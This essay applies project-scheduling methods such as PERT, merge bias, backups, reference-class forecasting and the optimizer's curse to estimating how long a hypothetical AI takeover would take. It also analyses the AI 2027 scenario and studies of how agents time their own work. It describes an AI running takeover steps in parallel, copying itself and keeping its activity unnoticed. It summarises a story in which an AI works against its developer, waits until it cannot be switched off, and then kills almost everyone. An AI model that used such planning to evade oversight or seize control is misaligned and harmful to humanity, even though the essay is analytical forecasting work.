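| 0.37 | 76 | 140 |
| 1 | 60 | 248 |
| 2 | 52 | 475 |

More spread in branch durations helps a planner who needs only one branch to finish, but hurts a planner who needs all of them to finish. The harm is larger because the durations are right-skewed.

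With only two branches, waiting for the faster one saves as much time on average as waiting for the slower one adds. This is because the earlier and later finishing times in every run add up to the sum of the two durations. For two example branches, the average saving and the average delay are both 63 days. The equality holds for any distributions and any correlation between the branches.

The gain comes from starting every route. A planner who compares estimates and picks one route gets that route's duration, 141 days on average in the example. It could be longer, because the route that looks shortest is often the one with the most optimistic estimate. It is also hard to predict which route will be fastest. According to *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011), the American atomic bomb programme initially supported five ways of producing the material it needed. The ranking of their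 prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

### Drawing choices and repeats

PERT can't represent a plan with alternatives, because at every merge point in a PERT network all incoming branches must finish before the next step can start. Pritsker's *GERT* (1966), short for Graphical Evaluation and Review Technique, describes a more general method that grew out of work on the Apollo spacecraft countdown. GERT adds an "any" point, where the next step starts as soon as the first branch finishes, and an either-or point, where exactly one of the incoming branches happens in each run. One of Pritsker's examples is a space mission that needs both of its vehicles to launch and at least one of them to be able to manoeuvre.

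Each branch in a GERT network has a probability of happening as well as a duration. The calculation therefore gives the chance of reaching an end point and how long that takes if it happens. The Navy's planners considered asking for the same two numbers in research work. Pritsker could solve a network exactly only if all its points were either-or. The average time at an either-or point is a weighted average over the incoming branches. If a point must wait for all its incoming branches, its time is the maximum of theirs, and the average of a maximum is harder to find.

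Either-or points also allow repeats. Suppose a piece of work takes exactly 60 days and then faces a test, which it fails one time in four, and each failure means starting again. If p is the chance of failure, the expected number of repeats is

p / (1 − p)

Here that is one third, so the work takes 80 days on average. The standard deviation is 40 days, although every attempt takes the same time. Repeats can therefore give a step a long right tail even when the length of each attempt is predictable.

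Ballesteros-Pérez's M-PERT method has formulas for all these cases and is simple enough to calculate by hand. It merges steps and branches until one step represents the whole project. But it allows only one repeat, so it would give 75 days for the work above. If the work failed half the time, M-PERT would give 90 days instead of the correct 120.

Ballesteros-Pérez tested M-PERT on an invented bridge project that includes every kind of junction. PERT gives 133 days, M-PERT about 147 and simulation about 147.5. PERT's estimate may be lower partly because it leaves out repeats. Even so, the "any" junction did not save enough time to bring the project down to PERT's estimate, because three long parallel paths still had to finish.

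### A second attempt at every branch

Three interchangeable branches are probably rarer than three necessary branches that could each have a backup. If the planner starts two independent attempts at every branch and uses the faster one, the chance that all three branches finish within t days is

(1 − (1 − F(t))²)³

The median falls from 198 days to 110 and the mean from 248 to 126. This cuts the average for the whole plan from 448 days to 326.

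Backing up one branch brings the median down to 168 days, and backing up two brings it to 138. Each backup saves about 30 days, so protecting one or two branches doesn't solve most of the problem. A third attempt at every branch cuts the median only from 110 days to 83.

The planner can also wait and start a second attempt only at branches still unfinished on day 100. The median is then 161 days, with an average of one and a half extra attempts instead of three. Late branches deserve attention because a branch still unfinished on day 200 needs another 149 days on average, slightly more than the 141 days a fresh attempt would take.

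### Trying everything at once or waiting for results

The economist Richard Nelson illustrated the cost of parallel attempts with the example of an air force that wants a new fighter aircraft. Building a prototype takes 20 months and $10 million. There is a 40 per cent chance that tests then show the design is good, in which case finishing it takes 20 more months and $50 million. Otherwise finishing it takes 50 months and $100 million. Scherer adds the option of building prototypes one at a time, starting another only if the last one was poor.

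| Strategy | Expected time (months) | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 58.0 | 90.0 |
| Two in parallel | 50.8 | 88.0 |
| Three in parallel | 46.5 | 90.8 |
| Up to three, one after another | 65.7 | 80.4 |

Building two prototypes in parallel is faster and cheaper than building one, because the better chance of a good design is worth more than the second prototype costs. Building three saves more time but costs more than building two. Building prototypes one after another is the cheapest option and the slowest. If a month's delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, building three is the best of the parallel options.

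Scherer also found that the best schedule for repeated attempts usually starts small. In one of his calculations, each project has a 5 per cent chance of success and the planner wants a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The cheapest plan over six periods is to start 6 projects in the first, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping when one succeeds, so many of the later projects never have to start. If the planner learns something from each result that helps with the next attempt, the case for going one at a time gets stronger.

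A planner in a hurry would run more attempts in parallel. In Scherer's models, more parallel attempts are worthwhile when the result is worth more per year and when each attempt is less likely to succeed. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel development when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which route is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. An imagined takeover plan probably meets the first two of Nelson's conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the step, since an AI system may be able to produce a second design for very little money, while a second factory would cost about as much as the first.

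If the planner chooses each step after seeing earlier results, the schedule becomes a set of rules, such as "start route B if route A has failed by day 60". *Project planning with alternative technologies in uncertain environments* (Creemers, De Reyck and Leus) gives a method for computing such rules when steps can fail and the planner has other technologies to fall back on. The method finds which alternatives to pursue and when, but the alternatives must be known in advance. Hazır and Ulusoy (2019) describe a distinction between small deviations, such as ordinary variation in step durations, and rare disruptions that add steps to the network or remove resources. A disruption can make the old rules useless, and the planner then has to draw a new network.

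A planner can also replan by moving people and equipment from finished branches to unfinished ones. In the run where the branches take 70, 110 and 190 days, perfect sharing of the work would finish all three together on day 123. If the work could always be shared perfectly, the stage would average 141 days and merge bias would disappear. Real plans won't achieve this, because extra people don't speed up a delivery or a chemical process, and people who join late have to learn the job.

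### Shortening steps, starting early and adding buffers

A planner can also pay to shorten a step. Halving the length of one example branch cuts the stage's median from 198 days to 168, as much as a second attempt at that branch does. Halving all three branches cuts it to 99. Shortening steps outside the critical path can also be worthwhile, as Swanson (1973) pointed out in *Linear programming*, and computers can find the cheapest combination of steps to shorten. Making a step more predictable without shortening it is harder. Trietsch and Baker say that reducing a step's inherent variance is usually very difficult, and that people often confuse it with adding spare time.

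Starting long steps early works well if they don't depend on everything that comes before them. Suppose the three branches could start on day 100, halfway through the research stage. The plan would then average 351 days instead of 448, saving 97 of the 100 days of overlap. But the second half of the research may show that the branches were doing the wrong thing. Starting early also saves little for a very fast thinker, whose research stage is too short to overlap much.

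Buffers, or spare time set aside for delays, make a plan more likely to meet a date but do not shorten it. Trietsch and Baker balance the cost of finishing late against the cost of holding work already under way. If a day of lateness costs four times as much as a day of holding, the planner should aim for an 80 per cent chance of being on time. For the example plan, that means naming day 538 as the finish date, 140 days after the median. A takeover plan would need buffers if several parts had to be ready for a fixed event. An estimate of its length based on the named date would then be longer than the work requires.

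Trietsch and Baker also advise against leaving gaps between steps as protection. In simulations, schedules with little idle time had more merge bias than loose ones, but their total duration tended to have a lower average and variance. Most of the protection in a loose schedule goes unused, because the gaps are rarely where the delay occurs.

### Where backups fail

Two attempts at every branch need up to twice the people and equipment at once, but the total work rises much less. The three example branches add up to an average of 424 days of work without backups and 472 with them, provided that the slower attempt stops as soon as the faster one finishes. The difficulty is having enough capacity at the start. If the planner has only enough for three attempts and splits it among six, so that each takes twice as long, backups delay the plan, raising its median duration from 198 days to 220.

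An AI system that can copy itself might have plenty of attention for extra attempts, but copying does not produce laboratories, materials or willing suppliers. Doing more work at once also gives people more chances to notice it, which makes the plan less likely to succeed.

Backups are also less useful if they run late for the same reasons as the originals. If the shared delay factor accounts for half of the log-variance of every attempt, a second attempt at each branch cuts the stage's average length from 216 days to 136. That saves 80 days, whereas a second attempt saves 122 days when all the attempts are independent. A backup that shares every cause of delay with the original saves nothing. Routes that differ in method, materials and people protect the plan better than copies, but they are harder to find.

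Some steps have no substitute. If the planner could back up two of the example branches so heavily that they took no time, but the third had only one possible route, the stage would still average 141 days and the whole plan 341, the same as PERT's estimate.

### How many "any" points a plan has

Suppose a longer plan has four stages in sequence and no research stage. Each stage has three independent example branches. Some stages need all three branches, and others need any one.

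| Stages that need any one branch | Stages that need all three | Expected duration (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 992 |
| 1 | 3 | 803 |
| 2 | 2 | 615 |
| 3 | 1 | 427 |
| 4 | 0 | 238 |

Two people could agree on the duration of every branch and still differ by a factor of four on how long the whole plan takes, if they disagree about how many stages need only one branch. Adding up one median per stage gives 400 days, which is right if about 79 per cent of the stages need only one branch. Adding up one mean per stage gives 566 days, which is right if about 57 per cent do.

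Good backups can bring a plan's average duration below the sum of the means. If every stage needs all three branches but each branch has two independent attempts, the plan averages 504 days, or about 546 if half of the log-variance is shared. Both figures are below the sum of the means, so a planner with this much spare capacity could beat a PERT estimate, but they are still well above the sum of the medians.

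Which case is closer to a takeover plan depends on how many things the plan truly needs and how many ways there are to get each one. Each need adds to an "all" point, and the different ways of meeting it form an "any" point. A good planner would know more of these ways than the scenario's writer, so a count based on the written story probably misses some. The writer may also have missed needs, each of which makes the plan longer.

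The position of the "any" points also matters. With six attempts available, the planner could run two attempts at each of three branches, or run two separate copies of the whole stage and use whichever finished first. The median duration is 110 days with backups inside the branches and 142 days with separate copies. A separate copy helps only if all three of its branches are quick, whereas backups inside the branches let the planner combine the fastest attempt at each. However, two completely different plans might share fewer causes of delay, and could do better than backups inside the branches if shared delays are large.

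## Whether duration estimates run short: the record of real projects

The calculations so far assume that the step estimates are right on average. If an estimator habitually guesses too low, the plan looks shorter than it is, and this error is in addition to merge bias. If the branches of the example plan have a true median of 130 days but the estimator gives 100, the three-branch stage averages 322 days instead of the 248 calculated from the estimate.

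### The planning fallacy

People often believe their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on students in five studies. Four of these compared people's predictions for their own tasks with the results.

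| Task | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Finished within the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Academic project | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Household or personal project | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School assignment | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| Computer exercise | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The thesis figures understate the delay because the averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. The researchers also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The answers averaged 48.6 days, and only about half finished by their own worst-case date.

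Part of this gap may arise because people give the most likely duration instead of the mean. If a task's duration is lognormal and 30 per cent of people finish within the most likely duration, the coefficient of variation is about 0.57 and the mean is 1.53 times the most likely duration. The thesis students took 1.64 times as long as they predicted, which is not much more. But this can't explain their worst-case estimates, which should almost never have been exceeded and turned out to be close to the median.

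The researchers had students say their thoughts aloud while predicting. About 71 per cent of the thoughts were plans for getting the work done, 7 per cent were past experiences and 3 per cent were possible problems. Asking students to recall how earlier assignments had gone did not help much. The bias disappeared only when they also had to describe how the current assignment could plausibly end as late as their assignments usually did. That group predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, because overestimates and underestimates balanced out. Individual predictions were still off by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 days for students who had no such help.

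The computer exercise took only about an hour of work, but the students took nearly a week to finish it. They mostly misjudged when they would get round to it. Deadlines had a similar effect on the academic projects. On average, students had 12.9 days until their projects were due, predicted that they would finish in 5.9 and took 11.0. An AI system that works continuously on one plan would not have this problem, but the people and companies it depends on would.

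*Backward planning* cites later studies that found the same bias in personal, academic and work tasks, so it is not limited to students writing theses. In the fifth study, however, outside observers overestimated how long students would take. Each observer saw one student's prediction and deadline, along with the student's plans, past record or both, and predicted when that student would finish the computer exercise. On average, the observers predicted 8.5 days, the students had predicted 5.5, and the students finished in 6.8. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, which hardly any of the students had done.

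### Overruns in large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and his colleagues have collected the best-known statistics on overruns. Half of the more than 22,000 projects in their database finished on or under budget, but only 8 per cent met both their budget and their schedule, according to the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), which draws on an interview with Flyvbjerg's co-author Alexander Budzier. By these figures, about five in six of the projects that stayed within budget were late, so schedules seem harder to keep than budgets.

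Some projects overrun by far more than the average. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, gives an average cost overrun of 62 per cent. Among IT projects, 18 per cent had cost overruns of more than 50 per cent, and the average overrun in that group was 447 per cent. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, meaning that extreme results are much more common than in a normal distribution.

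Delays have a somewhat thinner tail than costs. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), from Flyvbjerg's group, gives the schedule overruns of 200 nuclear projects, measured from the final decision to build. The median project took 40 per cent longer than planned, one in five took more than twice as long as planned, and the worst took 23 times as long.

An abstract for *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) gives a mathematical formula for project delays. If activity delays are lognormal, the chance that a project's delay is at most z is

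G(z) = exp(−z_c / z)

where z_c sets the scale. For long delays, doubling the delay only halves the chance of exceeding it, so the average delay is infinite. The next table compares the nuclear overruns with this formula, set to match their median, and with a lognormal set to match the median and the 80th percentile. Applying the formula to percentages instead of days is a simplification.

| Share of projects with this overrun or less | Recorded | Lognormal | Fat-tailed formula |
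|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 104% | 104% | 124% |
| 90% | 145% | 148% | 263% |
| 95% | 163% | 192% | 541% |

The lognormal fits all but the worst projects well. In a sample of 200, it would practically never produce an overrun as large as the worst one, 2,200 per cent. The fat-tailed formula would produce two or three that large, but it badly overstates the overruns in between. It is therefore reasonable to model ordinary delays as lognormal and add a small chance of an enormous one.

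These overruns are for whole projects, so they include merge bias and can't show whether the estimates for single steps were too short.

### The nine-project data set

Better evidence on this point comes from the nine projects in the second family of Gevorgyan's thesis data. Trietsch and Baker again added up each project's activity durations, so waiting at merge points could not affect the result. They then asked what would have happened if the managers had used PERT's assumptions to set dates that each project had a 90 per cent chance of meeting.

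Eight of the nine projects would have missed their dates. If the dates had been right and the projects independent, eight or more misses would happen in about one in 12 million sets of nine projects. The independence assumption explains part of this result, but the main cause was that the estimates were consistently too short.

Trietsch and Baker then corrected each project's date using the record of the other eight, as they had done in the five-project family. With the corrected dates, eight of the nine projects would have finished on time, close to the intended 90 per cent. This is less impressive than it looks because the nine projects came from one family and were probably late for similar reasons. Optimism was also a smaller problem in the five-project family, where some estimates were too long and others too short.

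### Correcting a forecast by the record

Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate by the record of similar projects. It has three steps. The forecaster collects completed projects of a similar kind, finds the distribution of their overruns, and adds an uplift to the new estimate according to how much risk of lateness is acceptable. If X is the overrun of a past project, the uplift for a probability p of staying within the corrected estimate is

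Q(p) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ p

For the nuclear projects, Q(0.5) is 40 per cent and Q(0.8) is 104 per cent. These uplifts raise the example plan's 300-day point estimate to 420 and 612 days, compared with a simulated median of 398 days and 80th percentile of 538 days. The rough agreement is partly luck, since the example's branches were not modelled on nuclear construction, but both methods raise the estimate substantially.

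The two corrections overlap. Adding 40 per cent to the simulated median of 398 days gives 557 days, but this counts some delay twice, because past overruns already include waiting at merge points. The uplift suits an estimate made by adding single figures along one path. A simulated plan needs a correction only for errors in its step estimates, like those in the nine-project data.

The measured results for reference class forecasting are thinner than its reputation suggests. According to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), it has proven more accurate than conventional forecasting, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, though an endorsement does not measure accuracy. In *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) tested the method on the costs of 18 road projects. They left out each project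 in turn, calculated uplifts from the other 17 and checked whether these would have covered the omitted project. The 50 per cent uplift was enough for 9 of the 18 projects and the 80 per cent uplift for 14.

This test could hardly have failed. If you remove each of 18 different numbers in turn and compare it with the median of the other 17, the nine smallest will always fall below the median and the nine largest above it. With the researchers' method of calculating the 80 per cent uplift, 13 or 14 of the 18 will always fall below it. The test shows that the uplifts describe these 18 projects correctly, but not that they would work for a nineteenth. A stronger test would use older projects to forecast newer ones.

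The choice of reference class also matters. Most of the "similar" projects in the nuclear waste analysis were power stations, which supplied 177 of the 200 schedule overruns. The researchers listed 87 waste storage and research facilities but had usable schedule figures for only 23. They pooled the groups because statistical tests found no significant difference between them, but with groups of 9 or 14 projects, such tests can detect only very large differences. The Swiss energy foundation that commissioned the analysis had already called for a larger safety surcharge on the cost of waste storage.

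Other researchers have sharply criticized Flyvbjerg's samples and baselines, and his explanation that optimism and deliberate understatement cause most overruns. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors reply that critics mix baselines, use unreliable data and leave out outliers. The baseline matters because the size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. The Hong Kong government estimates each project's cost at three stages, and the last estimate is usually much closer to the final cost. A takeover scenario is at a far earlier stage than any of these, with no design, site or contractor, so an overrun measured from the final decision to build is probably too small a correction.

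### Work that finishes early

Some projects come in under their estimates. Six of the 18 Hong Kong road projects came in below their base estimates, by between 7 and 52 per cent. A British transport official told Flyvbjerg and colleagues that, after years of using reference class forecasts, costs were staying under control and the uplifts had become too high. Steps in the house-building project described earlier also tended to finish early.

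The Parkinson effect hides this kind of padding in schedule records. If a manager adds a third to every estimate and the work expands to fill the added time, the estimates will look accurate and the project well run. Anyone who uses those durations to time an AI system's plan will overstate how long the work has to take.

Urgent programmes can also go much faster than the record suggests. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. Most earlier vaccines had taken many years. Companies started manufacturing before the trials finished, and governments paid for doses they might have had to throw away. But the programme still missed some of its target dates. American officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a first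 dose by then.

The vaccine programme was therefore very fast by historical standards but later than planned. A reference class forecast depends on whether it compares projects with earlier projects or with their own plans. An estimate of takeover time based on how long comparable human projects took will probably be too long if the AI system spends freely and runs steps in parallel. If the estimate instead starts from an ambitious plan that already assumes those advantages, it still has to allow for an overrun.

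Heavily planned projects may be another exception. According to the Project Management Institute, most projects spend 3 to 5 per cent of their total cost on planning, while those that deliver on time, on budget and with the promised benefits spend 20 to 30 per cent. Only about one in 200 projects manages all three, and careful planning may be more common in projects that are easier anyway. Still, an AI system that can plan with little effort would be more like the heavy planners than like the average project.

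### The optimizer's curse

A planner who compares several plans and picks the one that looks quickest will underestimate how long it takes, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten plans each truly take 250 days, and the planner's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 50 days. Some estimates will be too low and some too high. The lowest of ten normally distributed estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the plan that looks shortest has an expected estimate of

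250 − 1.54 × 50 ≈ 173 days

The planner chooses the plan with the shortest estimate and finds that it takes 250 days. This is the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the planner considers more plans. With three plans, the expected estimate for the chosen plan is about 208 days. With 30, the shortfall is about two standard deviations, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes, and the expected estimate falls to about 148 days.

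The optimizer's curse is weaker when some plans really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, consider a choice among three options whose estimates each have a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is 0.85 if all three are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 if they are three apart. The chance of picking the best option rises across these cases from 33 to 73 to 98 per cent. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

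Choosing the shortest estimate also favours plans that the planner understands badly. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 20 days for the five familiar plans among the ten and 80 days for the five unfamiliar ones. The lowest estimate then averages about 227 days among the familiar plans and about 157 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will usually choose an unfamiliar plan even though all ten take equally long.

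Pulling the estimate back towards the average corrects for this. If the planner knows that the true durations of such plans vary around 250 days with a standard deviation of 25, then

corrected estimate = 250 + 25² / (25² + 50²) × (estimate − 250)

This correction keeps only a fifth of the apparent saving. The plan that looks shortest of the ten would now have an estimate of about 164 days and a corrected estimate of about 233, which is also how long it would take on average. Choosing among plans still saves 17 days, not the 86 the planner expected.

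Shared errors weaken the curse without making the estimates more accurate. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all ten plans, the lowest estimate is about 196 days instead of 173. The common part does not affect which plan looks best, but it can still make all ten estimates too low.

### How AI systems time their own work

Current AI systems tend to overestimate how long their own work will take, the reverse of the planning fallacy. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked language models how many seconds they would need for 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text, and then timed them. Estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5 were typically about six times the true duration, and those from GPT-4o almost four times. Two small open models usually underestimated, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the true times.

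GPT-5 was also poor at deciding which of two tasks would take longer. It chose correctly in two of the 11 pairs where the task that sounded harder was quicker. Garikaparthi concludes that the models judge duration by how complex a task sounds. They have learned from training how long tasks take people, but have no direct information about their own speed.

A larger test with newer models found smaller errors in the same direction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents (models working with tools on a computer) on 222 tasks, including coding, office work and automated research. Each agent estimated how many minutes a task would take it, and was then timed in a separate run without a time limit.

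| Agent | Median forecast (minutes) | Median runtime (minutes) | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 15 | 13 | 63% | 2.6-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 15 | 10 | 66% | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 15 | 6 | 83% | 3.8-fold |

A constant correction would remove most of the bias but leave a lot of uncertainty. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average, but Fable's were only 1.3 times too long and Astra's 1.4 times, so most of Fable's and Astra's errors came from misjudging individual tasks. If the errors are roughly lognormal, the coefficient of variation after correcting the bias is between about 1.7 and 2.1 for all three agents. That is higher than the example plan's value of 1, even though these are short computer tasks that don't require waiting for shipments or officials.

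The agents did better when asked how long a finished run had taken. They were usually close, because the transcripts contained timestamps and other clues. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed those clues, Sol's typical error rose from 1.07-fold to 5.4-fold. An AI system with access to its own logs could therefore use its past runs as a reference class, and would have less reason than a student to explain away the slow ones.

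AI agents can also stretch their work to fill the time they are given. When asked to work for a set time, Astra finished within 5 per cent of that time in 63 per cent of runs. When asked to work 16 times longer, it typically worked about 12 times longer but improved its score on only 23 per cent of the tasks, and in a few runs it slept until the time was up. An AI system that gave other agents generous time limits could therefore lose the time saved by early finishes, as a human manager does.

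Researchers have also begun to use language models to estimate how long tasks take people. In one comparison in *BRIDGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 read a task description and give a single estimate of how long an expert would take. The prompts include example durations to anchor the answer, but no instruction to give a range.

### Timing an AI system's plan from outside and from within

An outside analyst who writes an AI takeover scenario has to invent the plan before timing it. That puts the analyst closer to Buehler's students, who pictured themselves finishing the assignment, than to the observers, who guessed too high. The observers had a deadline and often a record of earlier work, and their job was to judge whether an existing prediction was credible. Inventing a plan encourages the same neglect of problems that the students showed. The analyst can reduce this by asking someone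 else to estimate the steps, or by writing down how each one could run late before giving a duration.

Some causes of overruns in human projects have little to do with takeover estimates. Officials may understate a project's length to get it approved, but an analyst estimating the length of a takeover has no contract to win, and an AI system working alone has nobody to persuade. (A dramatic scenario may attract more readers than a slow one, which could bias the analyst toward short estimates.) An AI system also wouldn't put off its own work to do something else. The overruns measured on government megaprojects are therefore probably larger than the correction needed for the system's own work.

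Because of the optimizer's curse, an analyst who thinks of ten routes and publishes the quickest will usually underestimate how long it would take. An AI system that searches thousands of plans for the quickest faces a stronger version of the same problem. The system could correct for this if it knew how large its errors were. It could learn that from its logs for programming or research, but it would have few comparable records for physical steps that nobody has done.

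The overestimates in the AI experiments do little to offset this. At a hundredfold speed-up, the research stage of the example plan takes 2 days, so a threefold overestimate adds only 4 days to the forecast. The three branches take 248 days on average, and it is unknown whether an AI system would overestimate those too, because the experiments tested only computer work. If it relied on durations that people had written down, its estimates would reflect both the optimism in their plans and the padding in their schedules.

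Budzier says the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout is people on the project calling it unique, because they then stop learning from other projects. A takeover would be unprecedented, but many of its steps, such as construction, freight and equipment repair, have track records. An analyst can use these to correct the estimate for each step separately, even though no reference class exists for the whole plan.

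## Published AI takeover timelines read as schedules

The most detailed published story of an AI takeover is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors put online in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, almost month by month and has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI system that is working against it, and humans lose control.

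| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: an AI system that codes as well as the best engineers, but faster and more cheaply |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all the intellectual work in AI research |
| September 2027 | The newest AI system is working against OpenBrain |
| October 2027 | An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it |
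| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than any human researcher |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence: far better than the best humans at every intellectual task |
| 2028 | AI systems run special economic zones that build factories and robots |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AI systems arrange a sham treaty and a joint successor |
| Early 2030 | The robot economy has filled the zones |
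| Mid-2030 | The AI system kills almost everyone |

These dates give two very different takeover durations. The authors write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. The takeover took three or four months if it ended then, and nearly three years if it ended with the open attack.

The AI system spends most of the time in between waiting. In December 2027 it could already attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it prefers to build up influence slowly. Its successor also puts off the attack because more power makes success more certain. Mid-2030 is therefore the date the AI system chose, and it is little evidence of how quickly a takeover could be done. Readers have wondered about the delay, and AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the co-authors, has a section called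 "Why so long until AI takeover?"

Drawn as a network diagram, the story would be close to a single chain with two merge points. The treaty of 2029 needs the American and Chinese AI systems to be ready at the same time, and the expansion of 2030 needs both the factories and governments willing to approve it. In the story, nobody has to wait at either point. In a simulation of the same plan, the factories would be finished long before governments were willing to approve the expansion in some runs, and long after in others.

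### Mode, median and range

In a note added in November 2025, the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 had been its most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that its medians were somewhat later. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, shows how much later. It estimates when a superhuman coder will exist and includes estimates by professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch.

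| Forecaster | Median from the preferred model (80% range) | Median after allowing for everything else (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The model leaves out wars, pandemics, serious supply problems, and any slowdown by governments or companies. When Lifland allowed for factors outside the model, his median moved two years later. In the story, the coder arrives in March 2027, about three years before his overall median for the same milestone.

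During 2027, the AI systems in the story go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. The AI Futures Project calls this pace roughly its median guess and thinks the change could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, a range of ten weeks to five years. If the duration is lognormal, with a 10% chance of falling beyond each end of that range, the median is one year, the mean is 2.2 years and the mode is only two and a half months. If the chance is 5% at each end, the mean is 1.6 years. Under either assumption, a reader who takes the story's one year as the expected duration underestimates it.

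### How the takeoff forecast samples the time between milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and simulate how long it takes to reach the remaining milestones. For each gap between milestones, they estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or additional training compute. They then estimate how much AI systems would speed up the research at the start and end of the gap, and let the speed-up grow in between.

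The calculation for one gap is short if the speed-up grows by a constant percentage for each year of progress. If G is the time humans would need and the speed-up rises from v₁ to v₂, then

calendar time = G / ln(v₂/v₁) × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

The table applies this formula to the median of each gap.

| Gap | Human-only time (80% range) | Speed-up at start and end | Calendar time at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
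| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 and 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 and 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 and 2,000 | 1.9 months |

The three calendar times add up to about ten months, which would put superintelligence in January 2028, a month later than in the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland also allow a 15 per cent chance that the first gap takes no time, which would make the sum slightly shorter. Their simulated median is later, in April 2028. Skewed durations produce a difference in this direction, as in the five-step chain.

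The average is much longer than the median of about a year. The 80 per cent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so at least one simulated run in ten takes more than 72 years. These runs alone bring the average to more than seven years. The assumption that nobody ever adds training compute probably exaggerates this tail, but quoting only "about a year" from the forecast leaves it out.

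### Six gaps in a row

The *Timelines Forecast* model that both forecasters prefer treats the time before the superhuman coder as a chain of steps. It starts when AI systems have mastered a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the time to cross each remaining gap in their abilities. Lifland and Jurkovic define each milestone as strictly harder than the one before, so the gaps have to be crossed in sequence. All but one of the gaps have lognormal durations, so their modes and means can be calculated from the published ranges. The table gives them for Lifland's estimates, in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate. The model later shortens the total to allow for AI systems speeding up the research.

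| Gap | Median (80% range) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on large, complex codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 0.5 | 20.6 |
| Handling several linked projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 0.7 | 21.7 |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 0.9 | 13.2 |
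| Sum | 24.5 | 4 | 68 |

The same six estimates therefore add up to four months, two years or nearly six years, depending on which figure a reader takes from each. Adding modes caused the same problem in the five-step example, but the spreads here are much wider. The simulation avoids it by drawing a duration for each gap and adding the draws.

The draws are positively correlated, because Lifland and Jurkovic think that if one ability proves hard to reach, the others probably will too. Correlation affects the median of the total but not the mean, which is 68 months. The median would be exactly 24.5 months if all six gaps were perfectly correlated, and higher if they were independent.

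AI companies might instead work on all six abilities at once. If the gaps are independent, the median time until the last one closes is about 23 months, not the 6.9 months a planner would expect from the longest of the six medians. That is almost as long as the six medians added together. Because the spreads are so wide, waiting for the slowest ability cancels nearly all the time saved by working in parallel.

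The forecasters also disagree with each other. Jurkovic's six medians add up to about 17 months, and FutureSearch's add up to about 62. Adding a distribution to each step does not establish how long the steps take when there is nothing to check the estimates against.

### titotal's critique and the replies

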